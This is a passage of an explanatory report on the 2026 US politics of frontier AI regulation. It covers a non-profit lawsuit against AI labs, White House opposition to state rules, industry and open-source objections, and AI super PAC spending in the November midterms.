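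The legislators made their request to the companies five weeks after employees of those laboratories had asked the government for help, because the companies could not slow down together by themselves. Both requests were reasonable, but neither side could do what the other wanted. A letter from five state politicians does not protect a company from antitrust liability under the Sherman Act, and Bot Mutiny mentions a lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI company of illegally agreeing to slow down. Dario Amodei called for pacing nine days after the letter, but he gave other reasons, so only the timing connects the two.

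### The companies' warnings in court

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund, all non-profits, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court. They want an order barring these companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best current model, as Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*.

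Their main evidence is what the companies' leaders have said. The complaint quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. It also quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", and a filing in which Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

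The non-profits rely on California's law against unfair competition, which lets them sue over business practices that break other laws or harm the public unfairly. They also call frontier AI development a public nuisance. The executives' statements help prove that the companies knew of the danger, and would make it awkward for them to call it absurd. But knowing about a risk is not illegal, and drug companies, for example, know that their products can kill. The judge would also have to decide which models are "more capable", which regulators have not settled, and might well think that question belongs to the legislature. As of mid-November there was no reported ruling.

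Other plaintiffs have asked for less. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes Florida's pending request to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight states want a court to bar OpenAI from building self-improving models unless it can align them with human values. Both cases began with harm to ChatGPT's users, which is much easier to prove than a risk of extinction.

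The non-profits' suit could make future warnings rarer, because executives whose words may end up in a complaint have a reason to say nothing or to let a lawyer write the warning. But securities law requires companies that sell shares to disclose serious risks to investors, so the remaining warnings may appear in share prospectuses, which few voters read.

### The case against regulation

The White House opposes most binding rules. Trump values the AI industry for competing with China and lifting the stock market. When several AI executives called for pacing, he asked whether the leaders of any industry had ever wanted regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". One answer is that the executives are frightened. The usual alternative is that the rules would protect them from competitors, which assumes that the rules would not bankrupt them.

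In September he and the heads of the main AI companies signed an accord instead. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary, with internal and external auditors to assess safety, and reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". Voluntary measures depend on each company's willingness to follow them. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that Anthropic, which was then asking for stricter scrutiny of the whole industry, had chosen not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to Britain's AI Security Institute.

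The administration has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association of technology companies, argues that 50 sets of rules cost small firms most, because they cannot afford lawyers for every state. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to a proposed three-year limit on new state rules: "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government, so he and Schruers are closer on those risks than on chatbots for children.

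Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone in the AI race, and a slowdown would reduce its sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that talk of doom discourages investment that would make AI safer and more useful. He has also lobbied against limits on selling chips to China, and in December 2025 the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy one of Nvidia's advanced models. Members of both parties now want tighter chip controls in the annual defence bill. If they succeed, Congress will have restricted China's AI development for reasons that have almost nothing to do with the scientists' warnings.

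Supporters of open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and change, have a more principled objection. They say outsiders can find faults in a system only if they can inspect it, and that rules written for a few large companies will leave those companies in control. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in August 2026 that the idea of safety through "an extreme concentration of power" seemed inherently problematic. Many people who fear extinction share that worry, as the Pro-Human AI Declaration shows, but nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded. The Kill Switch Act avoids this conflict by covering only systems that a company runs for its customers, so its switch would not work on downloaded copies.

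### Who pays for advice in Washington

Critics also object to AI safety donors paying for staff inside government. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, with money from Open Philanthropy, was paying the salaries of AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics thought the advisers would draw legislators' attention to the risk of extinction and away from present harms. They also feared that the resulting rules would favour OpenAI and Anthropic, which had ties to the same donors.

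Horizon answered that its funders did not choose the fellows or tell them what to recommend. American scientific societies have placed researchers in Congress since the 1970s, and technology companies have also helped pay for fellowships. Congressional offices often have nobody who understands AI, and without fellows they would hear mostly from lobbyists.

Peter Haas described this as how expert networks normally gain lasting influence. But his experts were supposed to represent what a profession knew, and AI researchers are divided about the risk of extinction. A donor who funds only the worried ones can make a disputed view look like the expert view. Nobody has shown that a Horizon fellow changed a particular provision, and the strongest example of this concern is RAND's part in Biden's order. Publishing who pays each adviser would let legislators discount the advice if they wished, and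 would be just as useful for advisers funded by companies.

### Money and votes in 2026

Both sides spent heavily on the November 2026 US congressional elections, mainly through super PACs, which are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
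| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, venture capitalists; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | Dario Amodei; Anthropic |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

The spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which uses Public First's own figure for the group's spending. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a lower total of $79 million for all AI super PACs, counting only House and Senate races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave its money to a non-profit linked to Public First on condition that none of it was spent on elections.

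AI companies and their investors paid for much of both the campaign for regulation and the campaign against it, and the side that wanted regulation seems to have spent more. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and that a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent about $8 million to oppose him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future's victory lost it some support. OpenAI's employees protested, Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million, and another large donor withdrew.

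Leading the Future had an 85 per cent success rate largely because it backed candidates who were going to win anyway. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. In the largest exception, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost her seat in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Public First helped Scott Wiener win a seat in the House, along with Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law.

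Money did not reliably buy agreement either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose.

Democrats won both houses of Congress, and in an exit poll two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) describes winning candidates who campaigned against data centres, which voters blame for using up land and electricity. Extinction came up less often, though Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia used his victory speech to mock "tech titans" for building bunkers while warning of human extinction. He treated the warnings as a reason to distrust the people who gave them. A Democratic majority would probably have wanted to regulate AI in 2027 even if no scientist had ever signed a letter. The letters might still affect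 whether it regulates chatbots and power bills or loss of control.

The new majority may not be able to pass much. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, and at least 259 in the House. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted. A group that wants no new law therefore needs the support of only 41 senators or the president, so Leading the Future has a much easier job than Public First.
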